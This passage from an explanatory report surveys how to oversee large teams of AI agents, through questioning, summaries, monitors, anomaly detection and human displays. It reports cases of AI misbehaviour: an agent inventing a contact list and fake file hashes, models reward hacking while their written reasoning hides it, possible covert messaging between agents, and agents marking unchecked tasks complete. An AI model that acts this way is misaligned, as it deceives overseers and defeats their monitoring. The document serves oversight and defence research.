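Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, chooses which agent should speak next and what to ask it. It works in rounds:

1. Each agent states how likely it thinks each possible answer is.
2. The system measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how long the discussion has become, and whether the last message repeated old information or added something relevant. It also flags premature consensus, where the group becomes confident early on with little new evidence.
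3. A controller picks one of four requests. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or contribute after a long silence.
4. For a challenge or an explanation, the system asks the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average. For a new fact or a contribution, it asks the agent that has spoken least.
5. All the agents read the reply and update their estimates.

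Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best controller averaged 83%, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. That controller was also the simplest and followed fixed rules. It asks for a challenge when the group is confident on weak evidence, for an explanation when members disagree, and for a new fact when messages become repetitive. Otherwise it asks a quiet agent to contribute. When Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time, removing the request to quiet agents hurt performance the most, and removing the request to explain disagreements hurt it the least.

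Consilience also beat single agents that had all the facts, by an average of 13 percentage points. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, agents with all the facts scored 36.6%, groups that talked in a fixed order scored 49.8%, and the best controller scored 66.8%. Putting every fact into one context therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will connect them, and a good sequence of questions can help it do so.

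Babu and colleagues check the controller's choices with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In earlier runs, they measure the controller's regret, meaning how much worse its request turned out than the best one available. With 19 such runs and a permitted error rate of 10%, the 18th-smallest regret becomes the limit. The regret of the controller's next proposed request then has at least a 90% chance of staying within that limit, provided the new run is comparable to the earlier ones. If the regret exceeds the limit, the system replaces the request with the best alternative.

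This guarantee covers only one round at a time and is based on the system's own measure of a good discussion, so it doesn't imply that the final answer is correct. To calculate the regret, the system has to try all four requests from the same starting point and let every agent respond to each. A team of forty agents would need 4 × (1 + 40) = 164 model calls per round, plus the calls that grade the messages. Across the 12 models, the fixed rules average 82.4% accuracy without the check and 83.0% with it, so an overseer who wants accuracy could leave the check out.

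### A procedure for questioning a team

An overseer can combine these findings into a procedure. The experiments tested agents trying to reach a joint decision, so the procedure's value for an outside overseer is again an inference.

1. **Start from a specific decision.** "Will Thursday's deletion destroy payments?" gives the overseer a reason to ask about backups, while "Is the migration going well?" does not. Consilience likewise needs a list of possible answers before it can measure disagreement.
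2. **Choose whom to ask.** The first candidates are the agents whose tasks touch one of the conditions for the harm, which here means the backup, checking and cleanup agents. If the overseer doesn't know which agents matter, those that have said least are a good next choice.
3. **Ask each agent separately.** Li and colleagues found that weaker models quickly agreed with a proposal before the hidden facts came out. The overseer should store every answer before any agent sees another's.
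4. **Ask an open question, then targeted ones.** An open question, such as "What have you seen or changed that other agents may not know about?", can bring out facts that the overseer hasn't thought of. *BASIS* (2026) tests a similar instruction on HiddenBench, which tells agents to consider what others may know or lack. But the backup agent might still not mention the pause, because it has no reason to think it important. A targeted question about the latest backup removes that judgment from the agent.
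5. **Ask for facts and their sources.** "The data is safe" is a conclusion that may rest on a wrong assumption. The overseer needs to know what the agent observed, what another agent told it and what it inferred. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* includes a discussion format in which agents may forward only the facts they were given.
6. **Compare the answers and ask again.** If two agents disagree, the overseer can show each of them the other's evidence and ask what would explain the difference.

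In the migration, three targeted questions would be enough:

| Agent | Question | Correct answer | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup agent | When did the last backup of the old table finish? | Before Monday's pause | The backup service's list of copies |
| Checking agent | Which rows are missing from the new server? | The 3% on its list, all paid since the pause | A new comparison of the databases |
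| Cleanup agent | What will you delete, when, and what could stop you? | The old table, on Thursday night, whatever happens to the second attempt | The agent's instructions |

To answer a question, a model has to process the agent's context again. If each context holds 200,000 tokens, asking all forty agents one question takes 8 million input tokens, while asking only the three relevant agents takes 600,000. This much computation may be justified before an irreversible deletion, but it would add up if the overseer asked every few minutes.

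Questions can also change what the agents do. A question about backups might lead the backup agent to restart them, which would be welcome here, but another agent might abandon useful work because it mistook a question for criticism. The overseer can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent with the same context but no ability to act, then discarding the copy. If software has shortened the agent's context, the overseer can start the copy from the fuller version in the log. Consilience does something similar when it tries out several requests and keeps only one.

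### When all the agents agree and are wrong

A contact list in the AI Village shows how an error can spread until every agent confirms it. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment, the agents were trying to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. o3 made up the list for no apparent reason, and Sonnet created an empty file for it. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and produced the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version included three venues that the agents had contacted.

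One agent also gave false evidence for the false claim. According to a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported hashes for files that did not exist. The agents also came to believe they had lost responses to their sign-up form. An organizer told them this was "categorically" incorrect, and that one of them had probably hallucinated the responses before they all recorded them in memory.

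AI Digest observes that o3 invented things more often than the other agents, which tended to accept its claims and save them as facts. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such errors last. An agent that notices a contradiction within a session can check its log of actions, but after several rounds of summarizing, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it.

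If an overseer had asked the four agents separately whether the list existed, all four might have said yes. This would have been a false consensus, meaning agreement without independent evidence. Separate questioning stops agents from copying each other's answers during the interview, but it doesn't stop them from repeating what they copied days earlier. Asking each agent where it got its information would have helped more, since the answers should have led back to o3 or to the empty file. Provenance records would show the same thing without relying on the agents' memories.

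Agents can also make the same mistake without communicating, for example because they are copies of one model and misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Suppose four agents are asked whether a backup exists, and each wrongly says yes in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong in one case in 10,000. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause that misleads all four at once, all four are wrong in about 5% of cases, 500 times as often. Asking forty such agents instead of four would not bring the figure below 5%.

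Using different models reduces the errors that come from shared training, but it doesn't stop a false claim from spreading through messages and files. The AI Village's agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they all searched for the list.

### Checking answers against the outside world

The best way to check an answer is to look at the source directly instead of relying on the agents' opinions. Anyone who opened Sonnet's file could see that it was empty. Two days before the event, the same agents thought nobody had signed up, until Claude Opus 4 looked at the form and found eight responses.

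The check must not rely on the claim it is testing. If the overseer asks another agent to confirm the missing rows and that agent only reads the checking agent's list, the overseer gains no new evidence. A new query to both databases would not depend on the list, but it could repeat a flaw in the original query, such as ignoring refunded payments.

Outside observers can also disagree. Engineers use the term gray failure for a fault that is too subtle to count as a crash. *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024) draws on cases from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and argues that the key feature of such faults is "differential observability", meaning that a failure detector may detect no problem with a component while the programs that depend on it are having trouble. For example, the backup service might answer every status request within a second but write copies that nobody can restore. The status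 monitor would report that the service is healthy, while an agent trying to restore a table would report that it is broken.

Both reports would be accurate because they describe different operations. A majority vote among observers would therefore be a mistake, particularly if most of them only check the status page. The overseer should instead test the operation it depends on, for example by restoring a few of this week's payments to a spare database. Huang describes Panorama, a system that applies this idea more widely. It analyzes a large system's code and turns any component into an observer of the others, so that the programs that encounter a fault can report it.

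The same approach works for agents. An agent that replies promptly and describes its work as finished may have produced files that the next agent can't use. The overseer should ask both that agent and the agents that receive its work, and try using the files.

Outside checks take time and can't cover everything. A database can show which rows exist, but not why the backup agent paused the backups or whether it plans to restart them. The overseer has to rely on what the agent writes to learn its intentions and assumptions.

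### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers looked for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut its designers didn't intend, such as tampering with a test. They found that monitors can be far more effective when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions and outputs. Reading the reasoning also let GPT-4o monitor models stronger than itself.

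However, training can make the reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged by the wording alone would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had grown.

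In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Both runs were small, and Google didn't use the affected run for any production model, so the exact rates may not apply to deployed agents. But the model left out about one hack in nine even at the start.

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a different penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version during training, also led to misleading reasoning. Models learned to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents could coordinate by hiding messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

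An overseer can therefore give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it leaves out. If the cleanup agent writes that it is deleting the table without checking for a backup, the overseer has good reason to stop it. If its reasoning never mentions backups, the overseer has to look at the agent's tool calls to find out whether it checked.

The reasoning an agent wrote while working is also better evidence than a later explanation, because a model can give a plausible reason for an action without having used that reason at the time. If the backup agent now says it always meant to restart the backups on Thursday, the overseer can compare this with what the agent wrote on Monday. Even if the two match, the payments aren't protected until there is a new copy of the table, which the overseer can confirm in the backup service's own records.

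## Condensing many records into one account

Suppose that by Wednesday evening each of the forty logs has reached 100,000 tokens, and that a monitor built on a language model can hold a million tokens in its context. All the logs together come to 4 million tokens. Something has to reduce them before one reader, human or model, can consider the paused backups, the missing rows and the planned deletion together. Four designs do this in different ways:

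| Design | Where the three facts can meet | What it can lose | Tokens to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's own report | In the orchestrator's context, if the agents reported all three | Anything the agents left out or the orchestrator got wrong | Almost none beyond the normal work |
| A tree of summaries | In the model that writes a group summary or the final one | Details that a lower summary left out | About 4 million |
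| One monitor that searches all the logs | In the monitor's context, if its searches find all three | Records that no search matched | About 300,000, if it reads only the three relevant logs |
| Several monitors with overlapping scopes | In any monitor that reads all three logs | Combinations of agents that no monitor covers | 36 million to cover every pair of agents, at least 142 million to cover every trio |

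All four assume that one organization can read every agent's records, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call "singular governance".

### The orchestrator's report

In many teams, one agent already collects everyone's results, so the simplest design is to ask it for a report. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a team in which an orchestrator directs four agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The orchestrator keeps two records. Its task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses and a plan. Its progress ledger contains the answers to five questions, which it answers again before every step:

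- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is the team making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

After more than two stalled steps, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. Without the full ledgers, the team's performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require tools.

These questions would be less useful to the migration's overseer because they are about progress, and a team can make steady progress toward a harmful result. On Wednesday evening, the orchestrator could correctly answer that the task is incomplete, that the team is making progress without repeating itself, and that a copying agent should try the missing rows again. None of the five answers would reveal that the payments are in danger.

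The orchestrator also can't report what other agents haven't told it. *AgentX* (2025), which compares Magentic-One with other designs, says that Magentic-One's agents pass on their reflections on tool outputs, not their whole contexts. If the backup agent reports that copying is now faster but doesn't explain why, the pause is never recorded in the ledger. Magentic-One's agents also all clear their contexts whenever the orchestrator changes its plan, so any finding they haven't passed on by then remains only in the logs.

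The orchestrator is sometimes wrong. Fourney and colleagues found that the second most common problem in Magentic-One's logs was agents marking tasks as complete without checking them properly. An overseer who relies on the orchestrator's ledger would repeat the mistake.

Later systems make the ledger stricter. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) gives every task four fields: an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that each pending task has an owner and that anything blocking a task can be traced, which makes it harder for an agent to claim false progress in vague language. But an entry that assigns the deletion to the cleanup agent and marks it as pending would pass these checks, and none of the four fields has room for a finding about missing rows. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user has to approve each new plan, so they could object to the deletion, but they would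 have no reason to unless they already knew about the rows and the backups.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, use the orchestrator's messages as a summary of the whole team's work. Their tool helps developers find out why an agent team succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others. It works in four steps:

1. It keeps the orchestrator's messages and filters out the other agents' logs, which contain a lot of low-level detail.
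2. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and starts a new segment wherever two consecutive embeddings differ enough.
3. A language model describes each segment as a milestone, such as obtaining a stock price, and merges similar milestones from different runs.
4. A developer corrects the list, and the tool then shows which runs reached each milestone.

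In a case study, an expert examined five runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. None finished. The milestones showed where each run had stalled, but the expert had to open the web agent's log to confirm why. A website had blocked the agent with a reCAPTCHA test, which is meant to stop bots, and the agent kept returning to the same sites. The agent raised no explicit error, and the orchestrator did not change its approach in time, even though it checks at every step whether the team is repeating itself.

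The expert could find the cause because InconLens keeps the original logs available, which an overseer with only the orchestrator's messages would not have had. Five other experts tried the tool on the same case and liked it, but Yan and colleagues did not test whether it helped them find causes faster or more reliably than reading logs would.

Some teams have no orchestrator to ask. Carlini's sixteen agents chose their own tasks and claimed each one by adding a file to a shared folder. These files show which agent is working on which task, but not what the agents have found. Cursor's first system had agents coordinate through a shared status file, and Lin reports that some of them changed it without first taking the lock that was supposed to prevent conflicting edits. Cursor then put planners in charge, with sub-planners for particular areas and a judge that decided after each cycle whether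 to continue. By the time Lin wrote *Towards self-driving codebases*, the company was running thousands of agents at once. In a hierarchy like this, a worker's finding may have to pass through several reports to reach the top.

### A tree of summaries

An overseer can build a similar hierarchy from the agents' logs. One language model summarizes each agent's log, another combines the summaries from each group of eight agents, and a third turns the five group summaries into a single page. Unlike the orchestrator, the first model receives a record of the pause whether or not the backup agent told anyone about it. But the log covers three days of work, and the model may leave the pause out of its summary because it seems routine.

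To illustrate, suppose that each detail has an 80% chance of surviving each summary, independently of the others. The chance that every detail needed for a conclusion survives is then:

| | One detail | Two details | Three details |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one summary | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| After two summaries | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| After three summaries | 51% | 26% | 13% |

The danger to the payments depends on three details, so the final page would include all of them only 13% of the time. The model that writes the page would receive all three 26% of the time, because they have gone through only two summaries by then. If it made the connection, it could warn the overseer directly.

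The 80% figure is invented, and real details aren't kept or lost independently. For example, a model that treats pauses as routine may leave out all of them. But as long as each summary loses something, facts that depend on several details are more likely to be lost than facts that depend on one.

The best remedy is to tell the models which details to keep. The overseer worked out on Monday what would have to be true for the company to lose payments, so every summary could include the date of the latest backup, any missing rows and any planned deletion. If this raised each detail's chance of being kept in each summary to 98%, all three would reach the final page 83% of the time.

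Without such a list, a model that reads one log may be unable to recognize an important detail. In the earlier payment times example, it would have no reason to keep one agent's choice of universal or local time, because that choice looks harmless by itself.

A better model at the top of the tree can't make up for such omissions. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be whether the company will lose payments, X the logs, and Z a summary that depends on Y only through the logs. Then

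I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X).

The summary can't contain more information about the loss than the logs do, and a summary of the summary can't contain more than the first summary did. In the earlier example with three conditions that each hold half the time, the logs remove all 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the loss. A summary that omits the backups can remove at most 0.29 bits. If the other two conditions hold, its reader has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the loss occurred.

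A summary can still keep everything important under the inequality. The overseer could learn as much about the loss from one sentence that gave all three conditions as from the full 4 million tokens. The limit also doesn't apply to a reader who can return to the logs, which is a good reason to link every statement in a summary to the records behind it. But links only help the overseer check what the summary includes, and someone has to search the logs to find what it left out.

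### One monitor that searches all the logs

A monitor with search tools can look up only what it needs. Starting from the planned deletion, it could look up whether the new server has every row, and find the checking agent's list. It could then look up whether a backup contains the missing rows, and find the pause. It can choose each search based on the last result, so nobody has to write out the whole chain in advance. The three logs total 300,000 tokens, which fit in its context.

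But the deletion is one of thousands of ordinary entries, so the monitor needs a reason to start from it. The monitor could investigate every hard-to-reverse action before it happens by identifying what would make it harmful. Fourney and colleagues give deleting files, sending emails and filing forms as examples of such actions, and recommend that agents stop and ask a human before taking irreversible or high-cost actions.

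Searching for words works best when agents write their logs to be searched. Carlini wanted agents to put "ERROR" and the reason on the same line, so that a simple text search would find both. The three entries in the migration report no errors and may share no distinctive words. Searching by meaning doesn't solve this either, because a paused backup resembles other maintenance work more than a list of missing rows.

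Clustering tools, which group similar records, run into the same problem. Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a detailed post-mortem on each task's logs and label the problems it found. The model then merged similar labels in batches until the list stopped changing. The researchers developed the labels on 200 samples and applied them to the rest. The most common label described agents that repeat an unsuccessful action without changing their approach.

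Clustering works well for problems that recur across many runs. In the migration, however, a clustering tool would probably group the pause with other maintenance, the missing rows with other comparisons, and the deletion with other cleanup work. The dangerous combination happens only once, so it would not form its own cluster.

A single monitor may also slow the team down if agents need its approval. Cursor tried an integrator agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, and Lin reports that it created more bottlenecks than it solved. A monitor that only reads the logs avoids this. If the monitor also has to approve actions, the company can require approval only for irreversible ones.

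### Several monitors with overlapping scopes

The overseer could instead have five monitors read eight logs each. Eight logs come to 800,000 tokens, so each monitor can read its share in full and nobody has to summarize anything. But a monitor can find the danger only if it has all three of the relevant logs. If the overseer assigns the agents at random, 7 of the other 39 agents will share a monitor with the backup agent, so the chances are:

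P(a given pair shares a monitor) = 7/39 ≈ 18%
P(a given trio shares a monitor) = 7/39 × 6/38 ≈ 3%

Overlapping scopes make it more likely that one monitor will see all the relevant logs, but they also require each log to be read more times. Each group of eight agents contains 28 of the 780 pairs and 56 of the 9,880 trios, so covering every pair takes at least 28 monitors and covering every trio takes at least 177. One simple way to cover the pairs is to divide the 40 agents into ten blocks of four and assign a monitor to each pair of blocks. This takes 45 monitors, and nine of them read each log. To cover every trio, monitors would have to read each log more than 35 times on average.

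Five monitors could also redistribute the logs among themselves at random every hour. After 24 rounds, there would be about an even chance that one monitor had read the three logs in the same round, but the monitors would have read 96 million tokens in total.

Grouping the agents by what they affect takes far less reading. The backup, checking and cleanup agents all deal with the old table or its copies, so the overseer can give their logs to one monitor. The overseer can then add random overlap to help find connections that nobody anticipated.

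A monitor with all the right logs may still fail to connect them. Single models failed some HiddenBench tasks even when given all the facts in a few short statements, whereas each of these monitors would have to read 800,000 tokens.

### Detecting anomalies across the team

These designs all work better when somebody knows what to look for. An anomaly detector can do without that because it learns what normal activity looks like. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, built one that covers a whole team of agents:

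1. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool.
2. From these events, it extracts performance measures, such as running time and token counts, and converts the text that the models wrote into embeddings.
3. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress the records of normal runs and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large error sets off an alarm. LumiMAS has one autoencoder for performance, one for text and one that combines the two.
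4. After an alarm, one language-model agent classifies the problem and another looks for its source.

Solomon and colleagues compared the combined detector with LogBERT, which learns what sequences of logged events are normal, and with a GPT-4o judge that read each agent's inputs and outputs. Half the test runs contained a failure, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often each method was right:

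| Failure | LumiMAS, combined | LogBERT | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes something up | 76.5% | 50.6% | 57.4% |
| An agent gives a biased answer | 66.4% | 50.8% | 90.7% |
| An attacker hides instructions in the user's request | 80.2% | 57.2% | 70.5% |
| An attacker hides instructions on a web page | 94.1% | 95.9% | 54.7% |
| An attacker puts false entries in the agents' database | 47.7% | 73.4% | 79.7% |

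The combined detector took an average of 0.057 seconds per run, while the fastest method based on a language model took more than 8 seconds. It was the most accurate on average, at 75%, but it also flagged 27% of normal runs. Having the classifying agent dismiss harmless cases cut these false alarms by about 60%. (The section on testing covers what such rates imply about how many alerts are real.)

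The comparison with the judge doesn't show how much LumiMAS gains from covering the whole team. The judge read each agent separately, but it also used an entirely different method, and GPT-4o is much weaker than the models available in late 2026.

A bigger limitation is that every failure in these tests began with one agent's mistake or with corrupted input, whereas every agent in the migration behaves normally. A detector that covers the whole team could in principle still help, because if two agents always use the same time format in normal runs, a run in which they differ is unusual even though both formats are common. Solomon and colleagues did not test a case like this.

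The detector also needs examples of normal work. Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and found that some changes, such as replacing a tool, required retraining. A company that migrates its payments database once has no such set of runs. It could train the detector on routine maintenance, but then it might flag the whole migration as abnormal.

### Harm that leaves the interaction graph looking normal

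An interaction graph represents each agent or tool as a node and each message or call as a link. *SentinelAgent* (2025) draws Magentic-One this way, with the orchestrator at the center, the other agents connected to their tools, and the shared ledger as a node for the team's memory. A program can then flag unexpected links, such as one from the cleanup agent to the company's payment processor.

The migration's graph would look normal all week. The backup agent contacts the backup service, the checking agent contacts both databases, and the cleanup agent contacts the old database, as their tasks require. If the graph shows only who contacted what, it looks the same whether the backup agent paused the backups or started a backup, and whether the deletion came before or after the second copying attempt.

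False messages can also leave the graph unchanged. The AI Village's agents spread the invented contact list through the same chat and files they used for everything else. The graph would not show that the backup agent failed to warn the cleanup agent, because the two might have no reason to communicate in a normal migration.

LogBERT's results support this concern, since it too relies on the pattern of events. It was the most accurate of the three methods when a malicious web page sent agents from one deceptive link to another, which left a distinctive pattern in the log. When agents made things up or gave biased answers, the pattern hardly changed, and LogBERT did about as well as guessing.

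A graph may be more useful for deciding which logs to read together. If it includes the data that agents affect, it will connect the cleanup agent and the checking agent to the old table, and the backup agent to the service that copies that table. An overseer could look for agents that affect the same data but never communicate, and assign their logs to one monitor.

### A watcher for each component

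Anthropic divides some of its monitoring by component. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's staff and agents merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September, so the company built a new system to manage them. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes a passage about how Anthropic monitors that system. The company assigns a separate Claude agent, called a "superfan", to each component, such as the cache or the merge queue. The agent has access to logs and performance data and looks for anything strange. Anthropic finds that superfans detect subtle and new problems and make its traditional alerts look one-dimensional, but the passage gives no figures for missed problems or false alarms.

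Congdon built a related prototype that monitors software just after a change, when many failures occur. An agent reads the code and writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software carries it out, and an agent investigates any failed checks. Congdon found that this produced clearer signals and used far fewer tokens than leaving the monitoring entirely to an agent. The prototype caught faults in systems that Congdon knew nothing about, though Congdon doesn't report how many.

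A component's records show the effects of every agent that uses it, so a watcher assigned to the payments database could notice that two agents had changed the same record. A watcher assigned to the backup service would probably notice the pause, because having no backups since Monday looks unusual even if the backup agent's log looks routine.

These watchers can still miss a danger that spans several components if each part of it has an innocent explanation. The backup service's watcher checks the pause, finds that a migration is under way and closes the matter. The new server's watcher finds 3% of the rows missing, but a second attempt is due. The old database's watcher sees a planned deletion, which is the normal end of a migration. Each watcher has only one of the three facts and a good reason not to raise an alert.

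To reduce this risk, watchers could share unusual conditions even after someone has explained them, since the backups are still paused whatever the reason. The company could also assign a watcher to a harm instead of a component. A watcher that ensures every payment has a surviving copy would need access to both databases and the backup service. Following Congdon's approach, it could write a fixed check that raises an alert if someone schedules a deletion while the new server lacks rows that no backup contains. Ordinary software could run this check every minute without using any tokens.

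Some facts about how parts work together don't appear in any record until someone tests the parts together. Carlini's agents were writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and tested it on the Linux kernel. To locate errors, the test software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault involved the files compiled by the agents' compiler. But some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, so a watcher assigned to either file alone would have found nothing wrong. Finding these pairs took further tests on combinations of files.

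The migration allows a similar test. On Thursday night, the company can rename the old table instead of deleting it, then check whether every payment is still available on the new server or in a backup. It would find that 3% are missing and could recover them by restoring the table's name.

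## Showing the state of many agents to a human

Suppose the person who can stop the deletion looks at a screen on Wednesday evening and sees forty green lights, one per agent, because every agent is running normally. The pause, the missing rows and the planned deletion are each a click or two away, but the person has no reason to click and goes home. A useful display would show how the three facts combine and how much time is left to act. Researchers have studied similar problems among pilots, firefighters and operators of robot swarms.

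### Three levels of awareness

This person lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's model of it, the most widely used, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The robot questions in this table follow a list in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025).

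| Level | Supervising a robot search | Supervising the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where are the working robots? | When did the last backup finish, which rows are missing, and when will the old table go? |
| Comprehension | Which region has the most working robots? | Which payments exist only in the old table? |
| Projection | How many more robots will reach the target in the next few seconds? | What will the company lose on Thursday night if nobody steps in? |

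Someone could answer all the perception questions about the migration and still miss the danger, because recognizing a joint fact requires comprehension.

The usual objective measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulated task, hide the screen and ask questions like those in the table, then score the answers against what was really happening. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, point out that this doesn't work during a real mission, because it interrupts the work and nobody knows the correct answers in advance. (The section on testing explains how an overseer can still use such questions as an audit.)

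The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves instead. They give ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern their understanding of the situation (U), three the demands it makes on their attention (D), and four the attention they have available (S). The score is

SART = U − (D − S).

The person who went home might give 6 for each rating of understanding, 2 for each demand and 5 for each rating of available attention. The score would be 18 − (6 − 20) = 32, on a scale from −14 to 46. Missing the danger raises the score, because a migration that seems free of problems demands little attention.

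Wattearachchi and colleagues compared SAGAT and SART. Thirty-one people each helped 20 simulated robots find a target, using a tablet to mark hazardous areas on a map and swiping to push robots along. Everyone did six five-minute tasks, two with each of three kinds of hazard, and answered 28 SAGAT questions per task. In the second round of tasks, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to get the robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and remaining distance was −0.61), but SART scores had no significant correlation with that distance.

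The two measures also correlated at −0.51. Wattearachchi and colleagues interpret this as agreement, but unless the sign is an error, it means that people who knew more tended to rate their own awareness lower. They concentrated on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, and choosing a round for that reason tends to exaggerate its correlations. With only 31 people, the true value behind the −0.61 could plausibly be from about −0.3 to −0.8. Even so, a company has little reason to treat an overseer's confidence as evidence that they know what is going on.

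### Can a team be aware of something?

For Endsley, situation awareness belongs to individuals, and a team has it to the extent that each member knows what their job requires. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues argue in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006) that it can also belong to a whole system of people and devices. In their example, a handheld analyzer detects a dangerous level of gas in a building. The firefighter carrying it reads the display and decides to leave. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

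The commander never sees the gas reading, and the analyzer has no information about the crew, but together they respond correctly. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the members of a system can hold different but compatible views, and that trying to make everyone share one view may direct attention to the wrong things. They consider a device aware, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information.

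*Distributed situation awareness* (2022), a look back at Stanton's work, describes this idea as controversial when he introduced it and increasingly relevant since. Stanton doesn't claim that it should replace other models of awareness. *State-Of-Science* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2017) reviews models of awareness in individuals, teams and systems, and finds that no single approach fits every problem.

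The important difference between the migration and the fire is that in the migration, nothing connects the facts to a person who can act. The forty agents hold all the relevant information, as the firefighting crew and its analyzer do, but no reading or pause in a doorway passes it on. If holding the information were enough for awareness, the team would be aware of the danger up to the moment it deleted the payments. Stanton and colleagues could reply that they define awareness as knowledge activated for a specific task, and no task in the migration activates these three facts together.

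An overseer can use Stanton's idea to plan, by working out where each fact is, who needs it and how it will reach them. They can then use Endsley's to test whether the plan worked, by checking that the person with the authority to stop the deletion understands what it would destroy.

### What displays for robot swarms can teach

A display can show every member of a group or the group as a whole. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared a display of individual drones with one that represented each collective in abstract form. A single operator supervised four collectives of 200 simulated drones each. Each collective had to find the best site within 500 meters, move there and then repeat the task. The operator could influence the choices and had to keep two collectives from moving to the same site. With the abstract display, the operators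 and drones performed better together, and operators with different abilities did about equally well.

In earlier experiments that Roundtree and colleagues review, abstract displays did as well or better when people had to recognize a swarm's structure or when the data connection varied. They did worse when people had to steer a swarm to one place and keep it away from another. A summary is useful when the decision concerns the whole group, but it can hide a problem developing in one member.

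The search experiment with 31 people shows how large the gap between a group and its stragglers can be. According to a companion paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), the participants completed 186 tasks in an area 120 meters across. The paper counts a robot as close if it finished within 12 meters of the target:

| Robots close to the target | Share of tasks |
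|---|---|
| At least one | 98% |
| At least a quarter of those still working | 95% |
| At least half | 85% |
| At least three quarters | 63% |
| All of them | 19% |

A search succeeds if one robot reaches the target, so the first row matters most. In the migration, however, one agent can delete the table and lose the company its payments even if the other thirty-nine do everything right, so an average across agents would be a poor summary to show its overseer. The experiment also tested only one interface, so we can't tell how much the display contributed to the participants' success.

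More information doesn't necessarily make a display clearer. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, using tablets to direct nine real robots that moved objects into a goal area. Each pair played four eight-minute games: one with no status information, one with it attached to the robots on screen, one with it in panels at the edges, and one with both. The edge panels included the other operator's latest commands.

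The students liked having both kinds of information best, and ranked that display highest for information quality and for understanding their partner's intentions. But they ranked it below either kind alone for clarity and for understanding what the robots were doing. Their game scores didn't differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.135). Patel and colleagues suspect that the pairs' improvement from game to game hid any difference, and nine pairs are too few to detect a small one. A company that chooses a display by asking overseers which they prefer could therefore pick one that doesn't help them.

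### When stepping in too early does harm

Robots in a swarm usually react to their neighbors, so a command takes time to spread. Suppose an operator tells a swarm to turn east. After ten seconds only a third of the robots have turned, and the swarm looks as if it is breaking up. If the operator now sends a correction, some robots will follow the old command and others the new one. Researchers use the term neglect benevolence for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it has settled.

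A display can help people judge how long to wait before giving a command. In one experiment that Roundtree and colleagues describe, operators controlled a swarm through a delayed connection. When the display also showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later, they did as well as operators with no delay. In another experiment, a display designed to make the swarm's overall pattern easier to see helped people learn when to give a command.

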